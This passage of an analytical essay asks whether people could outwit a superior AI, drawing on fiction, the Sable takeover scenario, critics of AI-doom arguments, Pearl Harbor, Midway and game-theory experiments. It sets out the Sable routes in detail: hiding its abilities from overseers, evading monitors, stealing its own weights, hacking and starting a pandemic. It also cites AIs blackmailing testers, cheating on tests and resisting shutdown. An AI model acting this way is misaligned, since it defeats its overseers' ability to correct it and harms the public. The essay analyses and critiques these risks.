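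The political scientists Young and Carpenter studied the narrower dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons. They explain in Good Authority that campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots" to attract public attention, and that journalists have adopted the image. Commentators had assumed that science fiction was influencing the debate, but hardly anyone had tested this, so the two ran a survey experiment. They found that watching science fiction was associated with reservations about developments in robotics, in contrast to the enthusiasm for AI in the Delaware survey. The type of film may explain part of the difference, since the robots in *Wall-E* and *The Terminator* are very different.

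Whether people like robots, want more AI research or oppose a weapon doesn't show whether they believe humans could defeat a superior AI. A viewer might welcome AI because the hero always switches it off, or might fear it and still expect the hero to win. To find out whether films make people overconfident, researchers would have to assign the stories at random and then ask viewers how likely a counter-plan is to succeed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports a 2026 experiment that used part of this design with non-fiction. One group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to test whether a single reading session could change their views. A version for fiction could show one group *Independence Day* and another *Colossus*, then ask both how likely a secret power cut is to work.

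## Two thought experiments: That Alien Message and the Sable scenario

In 2008, the year after he warned against treating fiction as evidence, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story in which humanity is a superior intelligence that escapes from a box kept by slow, rather dim aliens. He returned to the theme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. Three of the book's chapters follow an AI called Sable from the end of its training to human extinction.

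In both "That Alien Message" and the Sable scenario, the cleverer side surprises the other, which is the reverse of people surprising a more capable AI. The thought experiments are still relevant because people can't start planning a response until they realise they need one.

### A frame every ten years

The people in *That Alien Message* have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one at a time, always by a factor of exactly 256. Somebody has timed the changes to reach Earth at one-second intervals. Astronomers record them as binary digits, and have 4,194,304 digits when the changes stop after about a month and a half.

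Within the first 96 digits, people can tell that the message is too repetitive to be a compressed code. After five hours, it roughly repeats from digit 16,385, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide with 32 digits in each cell. The message looks like a picture, but not a flat one on an even grid, because neighbouring cells resemble each other more in one direction than in the other.

After years of work, researchers are left with two theories. The grid is either a view of objects in five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. To check that they aren't fitting theories to noise, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 digits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of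 any leading automaton. The grids are frames in a film of another world, arriving ten years apart. The third grid requires a major correction, but by the fifth people know almost exactly what they will see.

The aliens' message seems slow to people only because people think so much faster than the aliens. Three alien days pass between the aliens' first attempts to speak to humanity and the moment when humanity can act freely in their world. Half a billion years pass on Earth in that time, so people think about 61 billion times faster. One alien second lasts more than 1,900 human years, so a frame every ten years on Earth is about 190 frames a second for the aliens, the rate of a fast video camera.

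In the film, after thousands of years, people see creatures moving objects with their tentacles and making signs, and realise that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation running on an alien computer, that the aliens have badly underestimated them, and that they should keep seeming stupid. Another million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. People then spend thirty alien minutes, or about three and a half million years, learning alien psychology and talking their way onto the alien internet. They use it to order materials from laboratories and find an unsuspecting alien to mix them, which produces a machine too small to see that builds better machines.

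The aliens have some protection at first because their human captives can't send messages or reach the internet. They lose it by relaxing the restrictions without knowing whom they are dealing with. By the time they offer a way to reply, humanity has had a million years to prepare. If the aliens spent an hour discussing whether internet access was wise, humanity would have seven million more years.

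But the aliens could win at almost any point by switching off the simulation. The people in it could do nothing about that, and they avoid even looking for bugs in case they shut themselves down by accident. Their speed also doesn't make the post arrive any sooner. If a parcel takes an alien day to arrive, they wait about 170 million years for it, and one suspicious alien could shut them down at any time during the wait. The aliens lose because they never suspect anything.

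### What the alien story assumes

Yudkowsky wrote the story to answer people who say there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He agrees that the limit exists. Each new binary digit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. But he argues that the limit lies far beyond anything people achieve. To reach it, a reasoner would have to consider every hypothesis a computer could calculate, give the simpler ones more weight, and adjust the weights after each observation. This ideal, called Solomonoff induction, needs infinite computing power. The physicists in the story fall far short of it and still learn a great deal.

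That is a good answer to the claim that a little data must mean a little knowledge. Yudkowsky goes further and says that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though he adds that it might not prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. Three frames could hardly distinguish the two theories, because they predict almost the same fall. A mind that lists every simple theory will list the right one early, but to act in secret it must also know which one is right, or find a plan that works under all of them.

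Learning how to persuade the aliens is harder than learning their physics, since many kinds of mind could evolve under the same physical laws. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expected aliens to think like us because every problem-solver faces the same limits on space, time and materials, though he called his arguments for this "very weak". *Alien Encounter at Penn* (2016), on a linguistics blog, suggests instead that our experience with other people might not prepare us for alien signals. This problem is worse for the characters in the story than it would be for a real AI, because they start with only a grid of numbers, whereas an AI trained on human writing starts with a lot of information about people.

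The speed ratio is the least realistic assumption. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that they argue machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. At ten thousand times human speed, an AI would get about 82 years of thought in three days. Someone who spent 82 years preparing for one conversation would be formidable, but couldn't recover from every mistake by waiting for a new generation of geniuses.

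The story also assumes that humanity's actions outside the box succeed. The laboratories fill the orders, the helper follows his instructions, and the molecules assemble themselves as intended. Humanity has simulated these steps beforehand, but a simulation can be wrong, and repeating a failed experiment would take time in the aliens' world and give them another chance to notice. The plan also requires that none of the hundred million people who serve in turn on a crew of nine give it away. Yudkowsky's argument about data doesn't support these assumptions, so a reader can accept the argument and still doubt the escape.

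### What Sable does

The Sable scenario is set on Earth in the near future. A company called Galvanic has trained Sable, an AI with a long-term memory that reasons mostly in strings of numbers rather than words. Sable also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call parallel scaling. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts.

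Most of that total comes from the number of machines. Each processor produces a hundred thoughts a second, while a person reading at 200 words a minute reads about three words a second, so a single processor is only some thirty times faster. Two hundred thousand people can't write a novel 200,000 times as fast as one person can. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by supposing that the processors share memories like one brain. This invention, parallel scaling, is very convenient for the scenario because it lets an AI become dangerous overnight.

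AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story without it. In that version, Sable is a scaled-up language model that runs as many separate copies and reasons in ordinary text. AI in Context says that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. However, Sable's overseers can now read its reasoning, so it can avoid detection only if it hides its intentions better or they read carelessly.

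In the book, Sable escapes from Galvanic's control, gathers resources and helpers, and starts a pandemic. People turn to AI for treatments and hand over more and more computing power. Eventually Sable improves itself into a superintelligence and no longer needs anybody. Each stage depends partly on Sable's foresight and partly on things it can't control.

| What happens | Sable's foresight | Luck or human carelessness |
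|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning drifts into a form that overseers can't interpret | None, since this comes before any plan to escape | An alarm that worked on earlier models fails, and Galvanic carries on |
| It leaves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, unproved | It expects a proof to attract attention | Nobody discovers that it is holding back |
| It influences later versions of itself | It knows how Galvanic will train them | Galvanic trains them as planned |
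| It steals a copy of itself and runs it unmonitored | It prepares for a life outside Galvanic's control | Galvanic's security lets the copy out |
| It breaks into other computers | It prepares without revealing itself | Intelligence agencies blame human hackers |
| It starts a pandemic but keeps most people alive | It still needs people to maintain its machines | Laboratories are open to misuse, and for years nobody suspects an AI |

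Sable's decision about the Riemann hypothesis is the best example of foresight. Sable works out what its makers would do if they knew how capable it was, and gives them a less impressive result. Galvanic then makes the same mistake as Forbin in *Colossus*, taking quiet behaviour as a sign that nothing is wrong. But Sable gets the opportunity only because the alarm has already failed, and Sable did nothing clever to cause that. Galvanic had tested its safeguards on earlier models, and the new one happened to think in a way they didn't cover.

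Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic, the company that builds Sable, fairly careful so that Sable wouldn't win just because its makers were fools. According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, they gave the company AI supervisors and honeypots, which are situations that tempt an AI to misbehave while people watch. They think the most reckless real companies would be less careful. Kraus, however, says the team does no real safety testing. The two descriptions are compatible if Galvanic guards against the dangers it knows about but doesn't look for others.

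### Chances to stop it

Kraus thinks people could have strengthened every obstacle that Sable gets past. Researchers could treat reasoning that nobody can interpret as a reason to stop. Galvanic could protect its model better, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could check a stronger AI's memories and messages all day for signs of malice. These are ordinary precautions that people could take without out-thinking Sable, but they would have to take them before knowing whether it is hostile.

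Kraus also finds the scenario's world implausible, because it has no meaningful regulation, hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He expects job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and other trouble to put people on their guard before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus thinks would need a book of its own.

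*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that securing the whole world against even the most foreseeable attacks would be the hardest thing humanity has ever done, and almost surely wouldn't work. If people secured the laboratories, a rogue superintelligence might buy robots and build its own laboratory, or start a religion. Most likely, it would find some route that nobody can anticipate today.

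This may be true of a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one for most of the story. While it is short of money and machines, building a laboratory is much worse for it than using someone else's. The work takes longer, involves more suppliers and leaves more for an investigator to find. A precaution can help without closing every route, as long as the remaining routes are slower or more visible. The appeal to a route that nobody can anticipate is also too general, because it could be used to dismiss any precaution.

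Other AIs might be a bigger obstacle than human guards. Kraus says that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might resist one system's attempt to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Kraus answers that people don't need to control the agents perfectly, just well enough to prevent widespread collusion. This question is unsettled, and it doesn't come up in the Sable story because no other AI there is as clever as Sable.

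### One route among many

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the future will follow their plot. In *Resources for Part II*, they accept that a scenario can be very unlikely as a whole even if each choice in it looks plausible. They say the outcome can still be more predictable than the events leading to it, because many different sequences of events end the same way. *Why did you pick this setup?* offers other beginnings, including one where AI progress stalls for a decade and one where it is so gradual that nobody notices the day AIs become able to take control.

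Some arithmetic shows when this defence works. Suppose a route to takeover has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The route then has about a 26 per cent chance of working. With ten such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one works is about 95 per cent. But if every route needs people to miss the early signs, and there is only a 50 per cent chance that they do, the overall chance can't exceed 50 per cent however many routes there are. A failed attempt may also warn people about the next one.

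The dispute is therefore largely about how much the routes have in common. All of them require an AI whose aims conflict with ours, and most require it to remain unnoticed or unopposed while it is weak. A long list of weapons and hiding places does little to answer someone who doubts those conditions, though it is a stronger answer to someone who accepts them and thinks that blocking one particular weapon would save us.

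AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's boldest claim, that even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would beat us. It could copy itself almost at once, while people need some twenty years to produce an adult, and its copies would share one goal and never need rest. These are real advantages in numbers and endurance, but they depend on having enough computers to run the copies, and they don't justify being as confident that the AI would win as we are that a chess program would beat any human player.

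### Plots that depend on people

Adam Elkus thinks takeover stories go wrong when the AI needs human help. His essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) came out before the Sable story and criticises earlier ones in which an AI with no body gets its way by bribing, blackmailing and deceiving people. Elkus complains that only the humans in these stories face "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for everything that goes wrong when a plan is put into practice.

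Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret. Even with a dictator's power, he couldn't get accurate reports from his own side, because the informants and officials he depended on told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus adds that people are good at cheating systems that try to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers have acted together to push up prices, and businesses fill the internet with fake users and clicks. An AI hiring accomplices online might pay swindlers and learn from false data.

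This criticism applies easily to the helper in *That Alien Message*, who receives a strange story and some money and mixes the vials correctly the first time. A real helper might keep the money, tell a friend, or put the parcel in a cupboard and forget it. An AI can search for clever strategies that people might use against it, but these actions don't follow any strategy, so they may be harder to foresee than a deliberate counter-plan.

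Still, friction rarely stops every attempt. Like an ordinary swindler, an AI could approach a thousand people and need only one to do the job. The essay itself quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and scammers have already stolen huge sums and broken into important systems without being physically present. An AI could also read some messages directly, whereas Putin had to rely on an official's summary. Sable gets its most useful help from people who want a cure and willingly give it what it asks for, without being part of any conspiracy.

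Friction affects the defenders too. Elkus argues that a machine would struggle to control people, since even health authorities with enormous resources couldn't get Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. But a government could struggle just as much to get the same public to accept losing its computers. Elkus grants that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

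Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a similar case with animals in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He argued that Stephen Hawking, though much cleverer than a cat, couldn't have got an unwilling one into a carrier, and that Einstein, who could use his arms, might have failed too. He also cited the Australian soldiers who tried to kill emus with machine guns in the 1930s, and whom the birds defeated by scattering.

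The cat and the emus win without surprising anybody. The cat's owner knows how it will react when the carrier comes out, and the soldiers could see the emus run. In both cases the cleverer side foresees the problem but has no good way to deal with it. The same could happen to an AI that understands people well but controls very little, and an AI with no helpers would be in much the same position as Hawking.

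The animals' victories are limited, however. The cat's owner wants it alive and unhurt, which rules out most of the easy methods, and can try again tomorrow with food or a friend in thick gloves. The soldiers could go home with most of the emus still alive, and farmers turned to fences and bounties. An AI that only wanted people out of the way might be willing to hurt them, and one with a lasting reason to remove them might not give up. People who scattered like the emus could perhaps survive one kind of attack for a while, but the AI would still be running.

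### Whether the stories can be wrong

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to the kind of argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make in their book. One of the book's three parts is the story of Sable, and much of the rest consists of parables. The essay directs its charge of unfalsifiability, meaning that no observation could show the theory to be wrong, mainly at the book's account of what AIs want. Nobody can test the theory in time if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and friendly behaviour can't count against it if such behaviour may always be an act.

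They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office. The biscuits might be part of a plot to poison everyone, and many possible motives would explain them, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train chatbots over and over until they sound friendly, so we learn less about a chatbot from a friendly sentence than about a colleague from a kind act. This is a fair reason to discount what a chatbot says about itself, but it isn't evidence of hostility. If we discount everything an AI does in the same way, the theory is as untestable as its critics say.

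As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AIs have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks, and flattered users or encouraged their delusions. They say their theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare and that AIs are hardly ever caught plotting to kill everyone. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes dangerous behaviour in the real world harder to dismiss, but a break-in isn't a plan to exterminate humanity, and human hackers also break into companies.

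A commenter on a repost of the essay objects to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. The objection has some merit, since people reasonably act on arguments about events they can't safely wait to observe. Two theories can also make the same predictions until the last moment, so earlier observations can't favour either. But this supports being unsure which theory is right, while the book's title presents its conclusion as certain.

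The Sable plot is easier to test than the theory of motives. Researchers can check whether an AI does worse on purpose when a good result would bring unwelcome attention, or whether an alarm tuned on one model fails on the next. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists research behind several parts of the story, including AIs that resist shutdown and AIs that seem to realise they are being tested. Testing the parts separately can't show that the whole sequence would work, but it could show that one part is weak.

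Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after, and say that safety methods tested in the first period must work on the first try in the second. The essay instead describes a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. AIs might stay at that level for years while people find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes. This is the essay's best argument for human success because it doesn't require a brilliant surprise, but it does require people to be able to see the problems. An AI that conceals its abilities, as Sable does, would look safer in each test than it was, and could mislead people throughout the middle period.

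### Stories written to be won or lost

The ending of the Sable story, like that of *Independence Day*, is not evidence about who would win, because the writers chose it. Yudkowsky and Soares say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book. They call their plot "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since they expect the real future to contain details too strange for readers to believe.

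The two kinds of story depend on different mistakes. The aliens in *Independence Day* lose because they don't check an incoming ship, and Galvanic loses because it carries on after seeing something it doesn't understand. Companies and governments often make mistakes like Galvanic's. We have no record of how often a superintelligence makes mistakes like the aliens', but by definition it should make fewer of them than we do. The losing side's mistake is therefore more believable in the Sable story, but this doesn't support the story's other assumptions, such as parallel scaling or a public that never suspects an AI.

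A story can also support "people could lose" much better than "people would lose". One workable route is enough to show that people could lose, but showing that they would lose requires every route to end badly. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they had no room for ten stories, let alone a hundred. More stories from them would not help much, since the stories would probably share the same assumptions.

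Thought experiments are better at refuting bad arguments than at forecasting. *That Alien Message* refutes the argument that a mind with little data must be harmless by describing a way in which little data could be enough. Readers can also change one assumption at a time. If the speed ratio is ten thousand instead of 61 billion, the captives no longer have geological ages in which to plan, but they still have far more time than their keepers to prepare for a conversation.

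Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. They say that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A revised version of their own plot avoids both faults. In this version, Galvanic's staff see after sixteen hours that they can't interpret Sable's reasoning, so they refuse to train anything on its answers and keep its model offline. Sable may be as clever and hostile as in the original, but it hasn't escaped yet, and the staff have acted without knowing what it was planning. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply, as they argue on their website, that if three careful companies stop, a fourth may go ahead. All of Galvanic's competitors would therefore have to adopt the same caution before one of them built its own Sable.

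## Why people underestimate opponents: Pearl Harbor, Midway and laboratory games

Galvanic carries on after its alarm fails because two authors needed Sable to escape, but real armies and navies have missed warnings too. The Japanese navy surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, then tried again at Midway in June 1942 and suffered a disastrous defeat. Historians have records from both sides, so they can compare what the Americans had to miss for each attack to work.

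### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet in Hawaii. The attack killed about 2,400 people and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. The United States had a much larger economy than Japan and could read some of its most secret codes. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, asked how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared.

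Wohlstetter's answer rests on the difference between signals and noise. A signal is evidence that points to what the enemy will do, and noise is all the evidence that points elsewhere. After an attack, the signals are easy to pick out. Before Pearl Harbor, American analysts also had reports suggesting that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia, and History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists the Panama Canal and the Philippines as other possible targets. Earlier false alarms made the next one easier to dismiss.

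Some of this noise was true. Japan did advance southward, attacking Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. An analyst who had predicted the southern offensive would have been right about most of the Japanese plan and still unprepared for the attack on Hawaii.

Wohlstetter explains that nobody had put all the intelligence together. It was scattered across several government agencies, bureaucracy delayed some of it, and security rules kept some from the people who needed it. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took their call was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry about it.

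A better analyst could have avoided some of these mistakes but would still have faced false alarms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack comes on one day in a thousand, and that a warning sign appears before 90 per cent of attacks but also on 2 per cent of ordinary days. In a thousand days, the sign will appear about 21 times, and about 20 of those will be false alarms. With only this sign to go on, even the best analyst should give each alarm about a 4 per cent chance of being real. Greater intelligence might help to find other signs, but it can't make this one more informative. An AI watching for a power cut would face the same kind of calculation.

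The AI might not need to know which alarm was real. In a passage quoted in Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*, Wohlstetter advises governments to arrange in advance actions that make sense even if a warning turns out to be false. This is similar to defending against a whole class of attacks. A navy can't keep its crews at battle stations for years, so it has to ignore most alarms. An AI that could easily make a spare copy of itself might respond to all 21.

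At Pearl Harbor, the Japanese met most of the conditions for a successful surprise. Their fleet crossed the Pacific undetected, and the bombs fell before the defenders could organise a response. The Americans had thought of such an attack but hadn't prepared for it. The Japanese didn't meet the last condition, which was to destroy everything that mattered. The American carriers were at sea, the fuel stores and repair yards were intact, and six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service.

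### Midway

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers noticed that Japanese messages kept mentioning an operation against a place called "AF". Joseph Rochefort led Station Hypo, the codebreaking unit in Hawaii. According to *Battle Midway*, a US National Security Agency brochure, the Americans could read only 10 to 15 per cent of the Japanese naval code before Pearl Harbor. By that spring, they could read enough to make educated guesses about the Japanese navy's next move.

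Rochefort believed that AF was Midway, an atoll northwest of Hawaii. So did Edwin Layton, the intelligence officer for Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet. Officials in Washington had doubts. According to Sarah Pruitt on the History channel's website, they thought Japan might be preparing to attack New Caledonia, Fiji, Hawaii or even the American west coast.

To settle whether AF meant Midway, the Americans secretly told the base there to announce a water shortage. Midway then radioed naval headquarters in Honolulu that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. Frederick Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* describes this as an urgent message sent without code. About two days later, the codebreakers intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

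Rochefort's unit also estimated that the attack would come in early June, probably on the 3rd or 4th, according to Warfare History Network. Nimitz sent his available carriers to wait at Point Luck, northeast of Midway. On 4 June, they surprised the Japanese fleet, which had planned a surprise attack of its own. Japan lost four carriers and the United States lost one.

The trick worked because the Japanese listeners believed the message and trusted their own code. They apparently didn't ask why the Americans would announce such a problem to anyone with a radio, or who might be reading the Japanese report about it.

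Rochefort could read parts of the plan for the operation, so he didn't have to be a better strategist than Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised it. An AI with access to its opponents' messages could likewise defeat their plan without being able to invent one as good. Keeping communications secret is therefore at least as important as having an original plan.

A leak can also leave the attackers worse off than if they had never relied on surprise. Yamamoto spread his ships widely because he expected the American carriers to arrive only after the attack on Midway had begun. This made sense against an unprepared enemy, but the carriers were already there, and many of his ships were too far away to help. Officials who pulled guards away from other sites to stage a secret power cut would take the same kind of risk.

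Knowing the plan got the American carriers to the right place, but luck also had a lot to do with their victory. Japanese fighters and gunners shot down most of the torpedo planes that attacked first. The dive bombers that did most of the damage arrived soon afterwards, when the Japanese carriers were poorly defended, and one group had found them only after a long search.

### How often surprise succeeds

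Most of the major wars that began between 1939 and about 1980 opened with a surprise attack, and the victim usually had substantial evidence that one was coming. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts examined cases including the German attacks in western Europe and on the Soviet Union, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concluded that the victims were usually surprised because their political leaders didn't believe warnings from their intelligence services.

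One of his examples is Stalin, who had abundant warning in 1941 that Germany planned to attack, but thought he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. The signals in Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor are hard to recognise, whereas Stalin's warnings were plain enough and he didn't act on them because of this belief.

Barton Whaley, who collected cases of military surprise from the First World War onwards, gave more weight to deception. In 1969, he wrote that if surprise is the most important key to victory, deception is the key to surprise. An attacker who can't hide an army can still mislead the enemy about its purpose. Deception may be more promising than silence against an AI, because an AI that reads everything also reads whatever people plant for it. The Japanese fell for the water message only because they were listening. But the lie must agree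 with everything else the AI can check, which is harder to achieve when the AI has more sources.

The Israeli research institute INSS (2024) claims that every strategic surprise attack carried out at the start of a war in the twentieth century succeeded. Midway doesn't count against this claim, because the war was already under way. Even if the claim is right, it overstates the odds for anyone planning a surprise. Attackers can call off an attack when they learn that the enemy is ready, so the record leaves out many plans that would have failed. The Army War College's podcast War Room, introducing an interview with Betts, says that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones and attract less attention.

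INSS concludes that closed minds and groupthink can't explain why some surprises succeed and others fail, because every surprise in its record succeeded. But a weakness that all human victims share could still explain why they all fail to prepare. Or the situation itself may favour the attacker, who chooses the time and place, while the defender has to judge ambiguous evidence and bear the consequences of every false alarm. An AI might not share the human weakness, but it would still be in the defender's situation. How much we can learn from the military record about surprising an AI depends on which explanation accounts for more of these failures, and historians haven't settled that.

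Classifying every attack as either a surprise or not is also misleading, because a victim may expect war but be wrong about the place, as the Americans were in 1941, or know the place but be unsure of the date. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) similarly objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures.

### Guessing what others will guess

Battles differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how far ahead each commander had thought. Economists test this more simply with a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

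If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so you should choose about 33. But if they have all worked that out, the average will be 33 and you should choose 22. If they have worked that out too, you should choose about 15. This reasoning continues towards 0, the only number that everyone can choose without anyone having a reason to change.

Level-k reasoning is a model of strategic thought that counts how many steps of "they think that I think" a person takes. Suppose players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the usual version of the model, level-0 players choose without thinking about the others and average 50. Level-1 players respond to level 0 by choosing 33, and level-2 players respond to level 1 by choosing 22.

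Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tested this with 67 people, who played in four groups for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round, nobody chose 0, and about 10 per cent chose numbers above 67, although two-thirds of the average can never be that high. The average guess was 36.73, so the best guess was about 25. A player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to someone who had stopped after two steps.

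The players did better with practice, and by the fourth round the average in each group had fallen to between 3 and 17. But Nagel found no sign that most of them were reasoning through more steps. They usually reasoned about two steps down from the previous round's average, so their guesses fell because that average kept falling. A commander planning a first strike has no earlier rounds to learn from, and someone planning to switch off a rogue AI might not either.

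*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposed a slightly different model, in which each player assumes that everyone else takes fewer steps of reasoning, but accurately judges how common each smaller number of steps is relative to the others. The share of players who take *k* steps is e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>k</sup>/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. With an average of 1.5, about 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, 13 per cent take three and 7 per cent take more.

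In this model, a two-step player expects 40 per cent of the others to average 50 and 60 per cent to choose 33, which gives an overall average of 40. The player therefore chooses about 27, rather than the 22 in the usual version, to allow for opponents who may not be thinking at all. Averages of between one and two steps of thinking per player explained the results of nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable figure for predicting new ones.

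Their estimates vary a good deal between groups who played the two-thirds game:

| Group | Average guess | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

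The chief executives did no better than the 80-year-olds, although both groups were small, with 20 and 33 people. The newspaper readers had chosen to enter a contest, so they probably liked puzzles more than most readers do.

These results are good evidence that people facing a new strategic problem usually act as if their opponents think very little. The figures don't measure how far people can reason, because a game theorist who could explain every step might still choose 20 if she expects her colleagues to stop early. The model also assumes that players think they are a step ahead of everyone else, so its success can't prove that they think this way.

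Officials planning the secret power cut could reason in similar steps. An official who takes one step assumes the AI will carry on as usual and decides to cut its electricity. An official who takes a second step asks what an AI that expected a power cut would have done, and the answer may be that it has put a copy elsewhere. An official who takes a third asks what the AI would do if it expected people to look for the copy. If officials resemble the players in these games, many will stop after the first or second step.

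More steps of reasoning do not always help, however. An AI that expected people to be perfectly logical would choose 0 in the guessing game and lose. To win, it would need to know how real people behave, which it could learn from experiments like these. People can surprise a more logical opponent by being less logical than it expects, but only if it hasn't studied them.

### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

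In the guessing game, everyone has the same information. In *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) studied what happens when one side knows more. In the best-known version of their problem, you want to buy a company. It is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, and every value in that range is equally likely. Only the owner knows the value. The company is always worth 1.5 times as much to you as to the owner. You make one offer, which the owner can accept or reject.

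An offer of 60 loses you money on average. The owner will accept it only if the company is worth less than 60 to her, so the accepted cases range from 0 to 60, with an average of 30. You therefore pay 60 for a company that is worth an average of 45 to you. The offer seems good for both sides because, across all cases, the company is worth an average of 50 to the owner and 75 to you. Those averages include the cases in which she would refuse 60.

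The same thing happens with any offer *b* up to 100. If the owner accepts, the company is worth on average *b*/2 to her and 0.75*b* to you, so you lose a quarter of what you pay. The chance that she accepts is *b*/100, so your expected loss is *b*<sup>2</sup>/400. An offer of 60 loses 9 on average, counting the times she turns it down. The best offer is zero, as the Program on Negotiation's *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating* explains.

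Most people offer between 50 and 75. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which a buyer wins because he has offered too much. Samuelson and Bazerman found that uninformed buyers acted as if the other side had the same information as they did. Informed sellers who could name a price also didn't fully use what they knew. Better information doesn't guarantee better decisions, which is a small comfort for people facing an AI that knows more than they do.

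Practice helps much less here than in the guessing game. People who played repeatedly and were told the result each time continued to lose money. One reason may be that a bad offer sometimes makes a profit. If you offer 60 and the company is worth 55 to the owner, it is worth 82.50 to you, and you may conclude that 60 was a sensible offer.

*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), by Charness and Levin, describes a version of the game with no seller, in which people still made the same mistake. The mistake may therefore not come from misjudging the seller at all. People seem to find it hard to ask what would have to be true for their offer to succeed. This makes the game weaker evidence that people underestimate opponents, but the same mistake can ruin a plan against one.

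A counter-plan can contain the same trap. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a secret power cut would stop a rogue AI. The AI can see the preparations and knows whether the plan would work. It blocks 80 per cent of plans that would work and leaves the rest alone. Officials who get as far as the switch may feel encouraged, but their chance of success is now only about 17 per cent, because the AI has blocked most of the plans that would have worked.

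This calculation depends on the AI seeing the preparations. If it can't see them, reaching the switch isn't evidence that the officials will fail, and their chance is still 50 per cent.

### Assuming that the enemy thinks like you

Buyers who assume the seller knows as little as they do are mirror-imaging, which is intelligence analysts' term for the mistake of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. People can make this mistake about an opponent's knowledge, aims or view of what risks are acceptable.

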